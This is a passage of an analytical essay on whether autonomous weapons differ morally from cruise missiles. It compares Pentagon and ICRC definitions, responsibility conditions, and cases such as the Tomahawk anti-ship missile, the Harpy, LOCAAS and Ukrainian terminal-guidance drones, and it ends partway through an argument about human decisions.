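# Autonomous weapons and cruise missiles: whether a human being still decides who is killed

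## The question and the terms it depends on

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An ordinary cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead to coordinates someone entered before launch. Either can kill people whom the person launching it never sees, and neither needs anyone at the controls after launch. Many people who want to ban autonomous weapons raise no such objection to cruise missiles because, they say, a human being chose what the missile would hit. Philosophers, lawyers and diplomats have argued for about twenty years over whether that is a good reason, and over who is to blame when a weapon whose target no person chose kills the wrong people.

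The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) makes the contrast explicit. The institute is a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics announced the letter on 28 July 2015. By mid-January 2016, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed it, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. The letter calls for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". It gives the example of armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet pre-defined criteria, and excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones "for which humans make all targeting decisions". The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" at the end of 2013, according to the political scientist Sauer (2016)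 in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*. The phrase means that people must keep enough understanding of, and influence over, a weapon's use of force for the decision to be theirs.

There is no comma before those last words, so the sentence has two readings. The signatories may have been explaining why they left out cruise missiles in general, or they may have been setting a condition, under which a cruise missile escapes the ban only if people really did choose its target. The difference has some practical importance, since Sauer pointed in 2016 to missiles that could already target autonomously in the last phase of flight. The second reading seems better, because the signatories objected to a way of choosing targets, which does not depend on the type of airframe.

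They drew the line at human targeting decisions without arguing for it, taking for granted that such a decision makes a moral difference. Their case against autonomous weapons was mostly about an arms race in weapons that would be cheap, need no rare materials, and soon reach terrorists and dictators. A cheap enough cruise missile would raise some of the same worries.

### Two official definitions

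The US military set out its definition in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the older text had "human operator", but the department defines an operator as a person, so dropping "human" does not change the meaning. The wording may change again, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

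The department also has a category for semi-autonomous weapon systems, which engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Fire-and-forget weapons, which need no guidance from their user after launch, belong in this category only if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that, when the missile's seeker switches on, the only targets within its reach are the ones the operator selected. The classification therefore depends partly on how people use the missile. The same model, fired into a stretch of sea where nobody had picked out a ship, would seem to count as autonomous under this wording.

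A "specific target group" means something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a model of tank. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, a US website on law and security policy, tests this with a swarm of drones that a brigade sends against a formation its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the operator's selection of the formation still covers each tank the drones now hunt separately.

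The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, includes more about how the weapons work in its definition. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), autonomous weapons select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, information from its sensors triggers the strike on the basis of a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) defines a profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force, and describes it as technically necessary for any weapon that finds its own targets. An ICRC adviser concludes that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, not the user.

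The two definitions differ in borderline cases, but both depend on who or what selects the target after activation, and neither requires AI. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of the US Congress, notes that the Pentagon's categories depend on the operator's role rather than technical sophistication, and the ICRC says an autonomous weapon may be rudimentary. Both definitions exclude weapons that only navigate by themselves or home in on an object a person has already picked. They also exclude decision-support systems, which are software that proposes or ranks targets while a person gives formal approval.

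| Weapon in use | US Department of Defense | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Missile sent to an object or place that a person chose | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Missile sent at a chosen formation, where its seeker settles which vehicle to hit | Semi-autonomous | Open to argument, since the user has not chosen the specific vehicle |
| Gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself while an operator can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous |
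| Mine | Outside the directive | Autonomous |

A mine fits the ICRC's description, because its pressure plate is a sensor and a weight is its target profile. The department excludes mines from the directive but does not deny that they select and engage targets. Other writers prefer a much narrower definition. Sauer calls ship-defence guns "automatic", because they repeat preprogrammed actions within tight limits, and keeps "autonomous" for mobile systems that would seek out a variety of targets in open surroundings. He concedes that the division is artificial and that autonomy comes in degrees. The wide definition is more useful for the moral argument, because it includes old and simple weapons that can serve as test cases. States have not agreed on any definition. Anews reports that at a conference in Geneva in November 2026 they gave their experts two more years to work on an instrument.

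Much of the public debate uses the language of the "loop" instead. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected or approved. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody supervises the weapon once it is active.

These phrases fit the official categories badly. The Congressional Research Service equates the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon with "human out of the loop", yet the Pentagon expressly counts supervised weapons as autonomous too. A fire-and-forget missile has a human in the loop in one sense, because someone chose its target, but nobody may be able to call it back after launch. The vocabulary also encourages the belief that US policy requires a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says there is no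 such requirement.

### Three senses of autonomy

Some of the confusion comes from the word "autonomy". In engineering it often means working without supervision, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. In the two definitions above it means selecting targets. A weapon can have either kind of autonomy without the other. A cruise missile flies unsupervised towards a target that a person chose, while a ship-defence gun selects targets under the supervision of a sailor who can switch it off.

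In moral philosophy, autonomy has a different meaning. A morally autonomous person can consider reasons for and against an action, including moral reasons, and govern his actions by his own judgment of them. Kant, who gave the idea its classic form, thought of it as the capacity to give oneself a law. People hold adults to account because adults normally have this capacity.

An argument that slides between these senses can look sound when it is not. Suppose an autonomous weapon has killed a family in a car, and the commander's defender reasons as follows:

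1. The weapon was autonomous.
2. When an autonomous agent acts, that agent answers for the act, and whoever set it going does not.
3. So the weapon answers for these deaths, and the commander does not.

The first premise is true if "autonomous" means that the weapon selected its target. The second has some plausibility if it means morally autonomous, because a general who gives a lawful order is not usually to blame when a sane adult soldier, on his own initiative, murders a prisoner instead. No single meaning makes both premises true, so the conclusion does not follow. A mine also selects its target, in the ICRC's sense, but nobody thinks that the mine is to blame for the injuries it causes or that the soldier who laid it is therefore excused. This argument removes one bad reason for thinking that the commander is not to blame for the family's deaths, but it does not prove that he is. Someone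 who believes that a machine could one day be morally autonomous would need to show that it had the relevant capacities, and skill at finding targets would not be enough.

### Responsibility and its conditions

"Responsible" can also mean different things, and three senses matter here. Causal responsibility is having contributed to an outcome, whether or not anyone can be blamed for it. A driver who hits a child running out from behind a parked van is causally responsible for the injury, and so is whoever parked the van. People are morally responsible for an outcome if others may properly blame or praise them for it, or ask them to answer for it. If the driver was sober, slow and attentive, he deserves no blame, though most people would expect him to feel dreadful. Legal responsibility is liability under a body of law to be punished or to pay compensation. It doesn't require moral fault,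 since a manufacturer may have to pay for a defect it could not have discovered. People who are seriously at fault may also have no legal responsibility because no law covers what they did.

When an autonomous weapon kills civilians, the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander who ordered its use and the operator who activated it are all causally responsible. Sauer's remark that a machine cannot be court-martialled is about legal responsibility. His further claim that the machine is not responsible in any meaningful ethical sense is about moral responsibility, which is the subject of the philosophical dispute.

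Philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible for an outcome only if the person meets two conditions. The control condition is that the person had enough control over the outcome. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or should have known, what the act might bring about. Without "should have known", a careless person could escape blame by never checking. Both conditions have roots in Aristotle, who discussed force and ignorance as excuses.

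A soldier who aims a rifle at an enemy and hits him normally meets both conditions. If an enemy agent has bent the sights and the bullet strikes a bystander, the soldier lacked control. If the enemy has dressed a captive civilian in uniform, the soldier had control but lacked knowledge, unless there were signs he should have noticed.

Autonomous weapons raise doubts about whether both conditions are met. According to the ICRC, users do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. But users do choose whether to activate the weapon, and normally where and for how long, and they may know its target profile very well. Neither condition requires complete control or perfect foresight. A gunner who shells a trench does not know which soldiers are in it, but few people would say that he is therefore not responsible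 for their deaths. It is hard to say how much control and knowledge are enough.

### Discrimination and proportionality

A commander is to blame only if something has gone wrong, and the standards for judging that come from *jus in bello*, the moral rules for conduct within a war. These rules differ from the rules on whether to go to war, and in the traditional view they bind soldiers on both sides, including the side with the better cause.

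Discrimination requires soldiers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. Lawyers call the legal rule distinction. According to the ICRC, it also protects soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A person's status can therefore change in a moment. An object's status can change too. A warship is a military object by its nature, but a farmhouse becomes one if enemy troops move in and may stop being one when they leave. This makes it harder to describe a military farmhouse in terms that a sensor can detect than to describe a warship, which is fairly easy.

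Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a legitimate target, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Harm and advantage have no common unit, and Sauer notes that weighing them challenges even the most experienced commanders. The judgment also depends on facts unrelated to the target's appearance. A tank beside a crowded market matches a target profile as well as a tank in an empty desert does. A weapon that never mistook a civilian vehicle for a tank could therefore still kill civilians wrongly if nobody had considered who might be near the tank.

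### Three questions to keep apart

Someone who objects that "a machine decides who dies" may be making any of several complaints. One is about who makes the decision, which the ICRC has described in different ways. In May 2021 it warned that autonomous weapons in effect replace human decisions about life and death with sensor, software and machine processes. Its 2026 paper insists that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. These statements are compatible if deciding to attack differs from deciding that a particular person will die, but that distinction needs defending. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) instead describes sensors, algorithms and actuators as implementing a human decision to attack that leaves the specific times and places open.

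Some people also object on behalf of the person killed, because they think a human being is owed the attention of another human being before being killed. If they are right, killing someone because a sensor matched him to a profile would wrong him even if he was a lawful target and a commander was ready to take full responsibility. It is not obvious, however, that the difference could matter to him, since he would also be dead if someone had entered his coordinates.

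Who is answerable for a death is a separate question from who decided on it. The owner of a vicious dog who lets it loose in a crowded park is answerable for the bite, although he does not decide which child it bites. A commander might likewise be answerable for a death that, on the best description, he did not decide on. He might also have decided to attack, in every sense that matters, and still deserve no blame for a death that no one could have foreseen.

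## What a person settles before launch, and what the weapon settles

Every strike hits a particular target, of a certain type, at a certain place and time. A soldier who shoots at a man he can see decides all four. With other weapons, the attacker decides some of them, and the rest depend on the weapon's sensors or the enemy's movements. Comparing weapons on these four points shows how far a person chose what a cruise missile would hit.

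### Eight weapons compared

The wind and the barrel can send a bullet astray, but it has no sensor, so it goes to the same place whether a soldier or a child is standing there. An autonomous weapon strikes because its sensors have detected something about the target. Eason (2021), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a master's thesis, uses the word "autonomy" too broadly in arguing that every weapon has some because machine-gun bullets might land 8 inches from the aiming point at 100 yards and 10 feet from it at 800. Eason is more convincing in saying that soldiers know roughly how their bullets scatter and allow for it, so a commander would not use a machine gun to kill one man in a crowded market.

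An artillery crew chooses a place and a moment, and although it may not know which soldiers are there, no sensor selects among them.

A land-attack cruise missile works in much the same way at a far greater distance. The American Tomahawk uses radar to measure the height of the ground beneath it and compares the readings with a stored map, which gives it a typical error of about 80 metres, according to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, an entry in an online directory of US missiles. Versions with conventional warheads also compare camera images of the ground with stored pictures, which reduces the error to about 10 metres. The missile uses these images to work out where it is, although the process looks rather like the use of a target profile. If the barracks at the chosen coordinates has become a shelter for refugees, the missile will still hit it.

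A Tomahawk flying at 880 kilometres an hour takes more than 80 minutes to cover 1,200 kilometres. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, note that some cruise missiles fly for several hours. The people who launched them may not know what is happening at the target just before impact, so they have to rely on what kind of place it is and how likely civilians are to be there. The planner therefore chooses the building, but usually not the people who die in it. With later Tomahawks, a person can make the choice closer to impact. Warrior Maven, a defence news site, describes a test in which the missile photographed a spot on an island and then circled while a controller in Bahrain studied the picture, confirmed there was a target, and sent back its coordinates.

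When a homing missile locks on before launch, the operator picks the vehicle or aircraft it will follow, but not where the strike will happen, because the target may move. Other homing weapons lock on only after launch, because the target is at first too far away for the seeker to detect. The oldest example in Scharre and Horowitz's paper is the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Some air-to-air missiles fly to a point in space with no data on the pilot's intended aircraft, and then look for anything that meets their parameters. The pilot must fire so that only the intended aircraft will be in view. Scharre, quoted in the *New York Times* (Lipton 2023), compares homing missiles to an attack dog that the police send after a suspect.

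The person who lays a mine chooses the place, but who is hit and when depends on who comes along. Scharre and Horowitz treat mines as a separate case because mines are simple and stationary. This reasoning is less convincing for the encapsulated torpedo mine, which Russia and China had in service in 2015. When a ship passes, the mine releases a torpedo that homes in on a nearby target, so the person who laid it has not chosen even the place of the strike.

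Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that searches a wide area until it finds a target of the right type. The Harpy destroys enemy radars by diving into them. With a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, it can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours. The American HARM missile also destroys radars, but it covers its maximum range of 90 kilometres in about four and a half minutes, so a pilot who fired one without knowing of a particular radar would probably waste it. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a loitering munition's sensor may be no more sophisticated than a homing missile's. The main difference is how long and how widely the weapon can search. CNAS's *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014) describes the Harpy as the only weapon of its kind then in use, although the technology was decades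 old.

The operator of the guns that defend a ship or base normally identifies each threat and fires at it, and lets the guns fire by themselves only when too many threats arrive at once (Horowitz, *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, 2016). Scharre and Horowitz count at least 30 countries that had or were developing defensive systems of this general kind by 2015. They concede that the operator may be too slow to prevent the first mistaken shot, though he can prevent further ones.

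The newest of the eight is the drone that guides itself over the last few hundred metres. Ukrainian operators find a target through the drone's camera and mark it on the image, according to the news agency UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. The software then keeps the drone on course for the target even if Russian jamming cuts the link to the operator.

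| Weapon | Particular target | Type of target | Place | Time of the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle bullet | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Artillery shell | Often nobody: whoever is there | Person | Person | Person |
| Cruise missile sent to coordinates | Person chooses the building, seldom the people in it | Person | Person | Person, up to hours ahead |
| Homing missile locked on before launch | Person | Person | Depends on where the target goes | Person, give or take the flight time |
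| Mine | Whoever sets it off | Person, crudely, by choosing the trigger | Person | Depends on when the victim arrives |
| Harpy | Weapon | Person (certain radars) | Person sets the search area, weapon finds the spot | Weapon, within a few hours |
| Defensive gun in automatic mode | Weapon, unless the operator stops it | Person, through preset rules | Person, roughly: near the ship or base | Weapon, while the mode is on |
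| Drone with guidance over the last few hundred metres | Person | Person | Depends on where the target goes | Person, to within seconds or minutes |

In every row, a person settles the type of target, however crudely. It is therefore imprecise to say that the Harpy "decides what to attack", because its user has decided that it will attack radars and has left open only which one. Users of the shell and the cruise missile choose a place or a building, and people die because they happen to be there. If a human decision about a killing had to be about a particular person, much ordinary bombardment would not qualify.

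### The cruise missile that searched for ships

The US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), in service from the early 1980s to the early 1990s, was a cruise missile that had to find its own target. Ships and submarines could fire it at targets 250 nautical miles (about 460 kilometres) away, well beyond the range of their own sensors. *Tomahawk Part 2*, a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing that relies mostly on a book by the naval analyst Norman Friedman, explains how the Navy tried to locate targets at that distance. The Navy combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and direction-finders, estimated how far each ship had moved since the last report, and sent the results to the firing vessel by satellite. The information was usually less than an hour old when it arrived.

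A warship can travel far in an hour, so the missile had to search for it. The missile flew toward the target's expected position and began a winding search pattern some distance short of it. A receiver checked for radar emissions typical of the intended ship while the missile's own radar searched for something to lock on to. Without the receiver, the missile might have attacked the first vessel it came across, including a neutral one. Once it had locked on, it flew in just above the waves. Nobody on the firing ship could update it in flight.

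Scharre and Horowitz class the TASM, like the Harpy, as a loitering munition, which a crew launches into a general area with no particular target in mind. According to Naval Gazing, however, the planners did have a particular ship in mind, the search pattern compensated for old information, and the Navy wanted 90 per cent of the missiles to hit the original target. The disagreement matters because Scharre and Horowitz's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, like the Pentagon's, depends on what the weapon is "intended" to engage. A TASM fired at one tracked cruiser would seem to meet that definition, whatever the missile actually hit.

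In a 1980s simulation of 139 anti-ship missiles, 17 hit the intended target, 53 hit other enemy ships, 8 hit neutral ships, and the other 61 apparently hit nothing. Of the missiles that hit a ship, only about one in five hit the right one, and about one in ten hit a neutral ship. This was a single simulation of a system whose value was in dispute, and the real rate might have been better or worse. But it shows that a person can choose a particular ship and the missile's seeker can still largely determine which ship is hit.

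### Two launches of the same missile

The difference between choosing a target and approving a description is easier to see if everything else stays the same. Suppose a destroyer carries missiles much like the TASM, but with fuel for two hours. A patrol plane identifies an enemy frigate 120 nautical miles away. Ten minutes later the commander orders an attack on "the ship at this position". At 475 knots, the missile will take about 15 minutes to get there.

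The person launching the missile knows which frigate he means to sink, what it was doing when a plane spotted it, whether there were fishing boats nearby, and roughly when the missile will arrive. He does not know whether the frigate has since turned, surrendered, or stopped to pick up survivors from another ship, or whether another vessel has come between it and the missile.

The next day he launches an identical missile with the order to attack "any warship of this class in this area in the next two hours". He knows the class, the boundaries and the deadline, and he may also know that only the enemy has ships of this class, which would make an attack on a neutral ship much less likely. But he doesn't know whether any such ship is in the area, which one the missile will find, when or where it will strike, what the ship will be doing, or who will be nearby. The day before, he could judge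 proportionality from a scene that a pilot had reported, but now he has to judge in advance every scene in which the missile might find such a ship.

The two orders also differ in what counts as success. If the missile sinks a sister ship of the frigate, it has missed its target under the first order but done what the commander asked under the second. The Navy seems to have thought of the TASM in the first way, since its goal concerned hits on the original target rather than on enemy ships in general. Naval Gazing applies a looser standard, calling it "not a bad performance at all" if half the missiles hit enemy ships. A commander who agreed would be giving something like the second order, even if his written order named a particular ship.

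The first order is also less precise than it sounds. A frigate that can make 20 knots can travel about 8 nautical miles in the 25 minutes between the sighting and the missile's arrival, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 220 square nautical miles. The area is π(vt)², where v is the ship's speed and t is the time since the sighting. If the report is an hour old at launch instead of ten minutes, t triples to 75 minutes and the area grows ninefold, to about 1,960 square nautical miles.

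Suppose this sea has, on average, one vessel per 1,000 square nautical miles that the seeker could mistake for the frigate, and that these vessels are spread at random. The chance that none of them is in the circle is about 80 per cent with the fresh report and 14 per cent with the old one. (These figures are invented, and real planners would do better because ships often hold their course.) So a commander with an old report could use the same words, "the ship at this position", and come close to ordering an attack on whatever suitable ship turned up.

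### "Cruise missile" names an airframe

Anyone who says cruise missiles are acceptable because a person chose the target therefore has to specify which missiles, and how people use them. The land-attack Tomahawk and the TASM had the same airframe but different guidance. When the Navy gave up the TASM, it converted the missiles to land-attack models, so a single missile could have been built to search for its target and later converted to fly to coordinates. The latest Tomahawk upgrade includes a version with a new seeker for moving targets at sea. Scharre and Horowitz themselves describe the Harpy as "essentially a wide-area loitering cruise missile".

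*Killer Robots*, by the philosopher Sparrow (2007), gives another example, Boeing's SLAM-ER cruise missile. Sparrow writes that its target-recognition system allowed it to choose a target once it reached its area of operations, but he gives the missile only one sentence and doesn't explain what "choose" means. If planners had loaded a picture of a particular building and the missile compared the scene with it, a person had chosen the target and the missile only recognised it. If the missile looked for anything resembling a certain kind of vehicle, it selected the target in the sense that matters here. Without an account from the Navy or the manufacturer of how crews used the system, the SLAM-ER is weak evidence that cruise missiles were already selecting targets.

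The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, would certainly have selected its own targets. The US Air Force wanted a 45-kilogram missile with a laser radar that could search for mobile missile launchers, air-defence systems and armoured vehicles for up to 30 minutes. Sparrow gives the search area as 33 square miles, but FAS's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* gives 33 square nautical miles, or about 113 square kilometres, slightly larger than the city of Paris. The missile would also have chosen between three ways of detonating its warhead, depending on how hard the target was. Planners expected it to cost less than $30,000 each if they bought 12,000, and a single B-2 bomber could have carried 192. One order to release them all could then have led to 192 attacks on vehicles that no person had picked out.

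Lockheed Martin at least showed that the idea could work. Warwick, a journalist at *Flight International*, reported that in a test an early unpowered version selected a Scud missile launcher from an array of tank targets. Parsch's *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS* (2006) reports that in March 2003 the powered version searched for a target and destroyed it without help. The company later added a satellite link so that an operator could intervene, because in many situations forces did not want an attack that nobody could stop. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that, according to Lockheed Martin, a test of this arrangement was successful.

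LOCAAS never entered service, and Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* confirms that it was cancelled. Gubrud (2015), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, says the programme ended in 2005 amid worries about its reliability, controllability and legality. The date may be wrong, because Parsch still described the decision to buy it as pending in September 2006. If Gubrud is right about the reasons, the military had doubts about letting a missile of this kind choose among vehicles well before the campaign against such weapons began.

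### How sharp is the line?

Philosophers distinguish an intention about a particular thing (*de re*) from an intention about whatever fits a description (*de dicto*). A man who wants to marry a doctor may have a certain doctor in mind, or he may simply want a wife who is a doctor. The commander's two orders to the missile differ in the same way. This difference in meaning is fairly sharp, but it doesn't always match a difference in what the commander knows.

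Suppose the enemy has only one aircraft carrier, and the order is to attack any carrier in a certain sea over the next two days. The order describes a type of ship rather than naming one, yet the commander knows exactly which ship will sink if all goes well. He does not know where it will be or what will be near it. Now suppose that a scout has just counted three tanks in a walled yard with no civilians in sight, and the order is to attack any one tank in the yard within the next two minutes. The commander can't say which tank the missile will hit, but he knows almost everything that bears on whether the attack is permissible, and much more than he knew about the carrier. A rare type of target settles what will be hit, but proportionality depends mostly on the circumstances, which a small area and a short time settle.

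The same problem arises with real weapons. CNAS (2021) describes an American missile meant to carry six smaller munitions, called BATs, up to 190 miles. A person would choose a group of armoured vehicles, and each BAT would then choose a vehicle in the group. CNAS treats this as an ordinary fire-and-forget munition, used against a group that an operator has selected. One of Sparrow's sources calls the BAT "a fully autonomous weapons system". CNAS's description fits the choice of the group, and the other fits the choice of the vehicle.

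Scharre and Horowitz think they can still distinguish homing missiles from autonomous weapons, because a homing missile with a short flight is useless unless someone knows of a specific target. This is a good argument about the HARM, but it depends on how long missiles can fly. If the HARM could stay over the target area for twenty minutes, then an hour, firing it without a known radar would gradually become sensible, with no clear point at which the change happened.

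Gubrud goes further and calls the line "fuzzy and broken". The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does not specify whether a person must select the target by name, or whether a location, a type or a pattern of behaviour is enough. If a person only has to nominate a target, he writes, even the robot from *The Terminator* might qualify as semi-autonomous. His main example is the US Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile. In a video by its maker, Lockheed Martin, the missile avoids unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet and identifies the one ship it will attack, all without contact with a person. The Pentagon nevertheless classed it as semi-autonomous. A promotional video is poor evidence of what a missile can do, but the Navy's own description supports the same reading. NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)* states that the guidance will use "less-precise target cueing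 data to pinpoint specific targets", which leaves more of the choice to the seeker than precise data from the crew would.

Gubrud proposes calling a weapon autonomous if it completes an attack without further human intervention, and then listing the exceptions a treaty should allow, such as missiles that fly to coordinates. That would avoid arguments about what a commander intended. But it would put a missile locked on to one tank in the same category as the Harpy. Only the list of exceptions could separate them, and whoever wrote it would need a reason to include one and leave out the other.

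Horowitz takes almost the opposite view. He sees no significant ethical difference between autonomous munitions, semi-autonomous munitions and arguably even bullets, because in each case a person chooses to launch on the basis of "presumably sufficient information". He admits that the Harpy would destroy a radar on top of a school as readily as one on a military base, but replies that the weapon is predictable because it does nothing complicated. This is only half convincing. Someone who launches a Harpy can predict that it will dive into a radar, but if they don't know what will be under the radar, they may not have sufficient information. Horowitz accepts that missiles able to loiter for days and travel around the world could raise other questions, which suggests that he too thinks it matters how long and how widely a weapon searches.

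The line is therefore blurred, and people can describe a weapon near it either way. But a Tomahawk on its way to a bunker is still clearly different from a Harpy on patrol. For a weapon in between, arguing about its category is less useful than asking how many objects could match the target description, how old the information is, and what the commander knows about the surroundings.

### What weapons in use were selecting in 2025 and 2026

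Most of the evidence from these years comes from the war in Ukraine, and the best of it concerns drones that follow a target a person has marked. In November 2026 Mother Jones reported that many drones in that war have software that takes control for the last 500 metres, which takes 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that the feature is very useful because operators often lose the signal just before impact. According to UNIAN's summary of the interview, he also said that all the systems now in the field keep a human in the loop to a considerable degree. He is well placed to know about Ukraine's drones, but he also serves in its forces. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* repeats his account from the same interview, so it is not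 independent confirmation.

*Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (První zprávy, September 2026) describes official trials run by Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology cluster, with the Ministry of Defence. Drones from seven manufacturers had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 metres away, and finish the attack without the pilot. Six of the seven passed. Brave1 says that the operator still decides whether to activate the autonomous mode. It also reported that successful hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it was set up to promote such technology and so has reason to publicise that figure.

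Ukraine's account of Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian airbases, describes more autonomy than target lock. Lorries secretly carried the drones close to the bases, and Ukraine says the drones hit 41 aircraft. It also says that when some drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when the drones detected targets. If that is accurate, people had chosen the bases and the routes, but on some drones a sensor may have determined the moment of attack, and perhaps which aircraft was hit. Ukraine was describing its own success, however, and its account doesn't specify whether an operator had already picked an aircraft for each drone.

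Claims that drones search for their own targets are weaker. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026), one expert says that an operator about to lose contact can guide a drone to the right area, where it searches for and identifies the target by itself. That would be much closer to the Harpy than to target lock. But he is describing what can be done, and he also says it is too early to talk of fully autonomous weapons, since a drone that went wrong on a long flight might threaten civilians or its own side. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade have said that the Bumblebee drone, made by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, can pick out a specific target and attack it with or without a pilot. "Without a pilot" could mean that nobody chose the target, or only that nobody steered the drone after a person chose it.

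Drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report that Mother Jones cites, and some of the drones were semi-autonomous. That figure includes strikes by drones that a pilot steered all the way, so it doesn't measure how many people died because a weapon selected them.

A more specific allegation concerns a Russian Molniya drone that hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that an analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had selected the target itself with an AI system. The report gives this finding, without naming the analyst, in the introduction to an interview with a spokesman for The Fourth Law, which sells drone guidance systems. A computer and a camera in the wreckage would show only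 that the drone could have selected a target. To establish that it did, an investigator would need its software or a record of the flight, and would have to rule out that an operator had marked the petrol station before losing the signal.

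## Whether the weapon makes a decision or carries one out

Even if an investigator proved that the drone at Zaporizhzhia had selected the petrol station by itself, people could still disagree about whether the drone had decided to kill three people. Some would say that it carried out a decision its crew had already made, as a shell carries out a gunner's.

Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, takes the first view, at least of weapons that target people. In an AFP interview published in Boursorama's *Robots tueurs* (2026), he objected that such weapons reduce human beings to data and that a "machine process" finally decides who lives and who dies. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) makes a slightly different claim, that when an autonomous weapon attacks, in some fundamental sense "there is no one who decides" whether the target should live or die.

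The following argument would support both of them, and it would make the difference between an autonomous weapon and a cruise missile one of kind:

1. When someone fires a bullet at a man or sends a cruise missile to a building, the weapon does to the target what a person decided to do to it.
2. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, settles which particular target it attacks.
3. So no person decided to attack that particular target.
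4. A killing carries out a human decision only if a person decided to attack that particular target.
5. So when an autonomous weapon kills, the killing does not carry out a human decision.

People seldom state premise 4, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because the killing might carry out a more general decision.

Premise 2 is true by definition if "settles" means only that the outcome depends on what happens inside the weapon after activation. A tossed coin settles which team bats first in the same sense, although it decides nothing. The argument can therefore work even if machines cannot decide anything, which makes Sparrow's wording safer than Gisel's.

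### People whom nobody identified

Premise 1 is true of buildings but often false of people, because whoever launches a cruise missile seldom knows whom it will kill. An officer who fires one at a barracks of two hundred soldiers has not decided to kill the cook in particular. If premise 4 applied to people, the missile would have carried out no human decision in killing the cook. Hardly anyone believes that, and anyone who did could no longer use the cruise missile as the example of an acceptable weapon.

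Sparrow distinguishes two ways in which a victim may be unidentified. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a barracks may not know who is inside, although someone with the duty roster could tell him. When a soldier lays a mine, there is not yet any fact about who will step on it. This distinction does not reliably separate cruise missiles from autonomous weapons and mines, because the guard may change while the missile is in the air, so who will be in the building may not be settled at launch. Sparrow thinks that neither kind of ignorance breaks the moral connection between the person who launches a weapon and the people it kills. He adds that the comparison could equally make people more uncomfortable with familiar weapons, since many already dislike anonymous killing at long range and a treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines.

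Someone who believes autonomous weapons differ in kind from cruise missiles can reply that a person chose the barracks as the missile's target, and that the cook died because he was inside. When a Harpy dives into a radar, no person has chosen even that radar.

This reply restores the contrast, but as a contrast between objects, whereas the original complaint was about who dies. The cook and the radar operator are both strangers to the person who launched the weapon. Choosing a particular building gives that person a chance to find out beforehand who uses it, whether there is a clinic next door, and when the cleaners come. Sparrow says in a note that the missile officer should be suitably confident that the people at the location are legitimate targets. That is a good reason for wanting a person to choose the particular target, but it concerns how much the commander knows, which can vary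 with either kind of weapon.

### Deciding on a rule

Suppose a man sets up a shotgun inside his shed so that it fires at whoever opens the door. A burglar he has never heard of opens it and dies. The man decided to kill whoever came in, even though he never decided to kill that particular burglar, and no court would accept a claim that no human decision led to the death. Premise 4 is therefore false as it stands.

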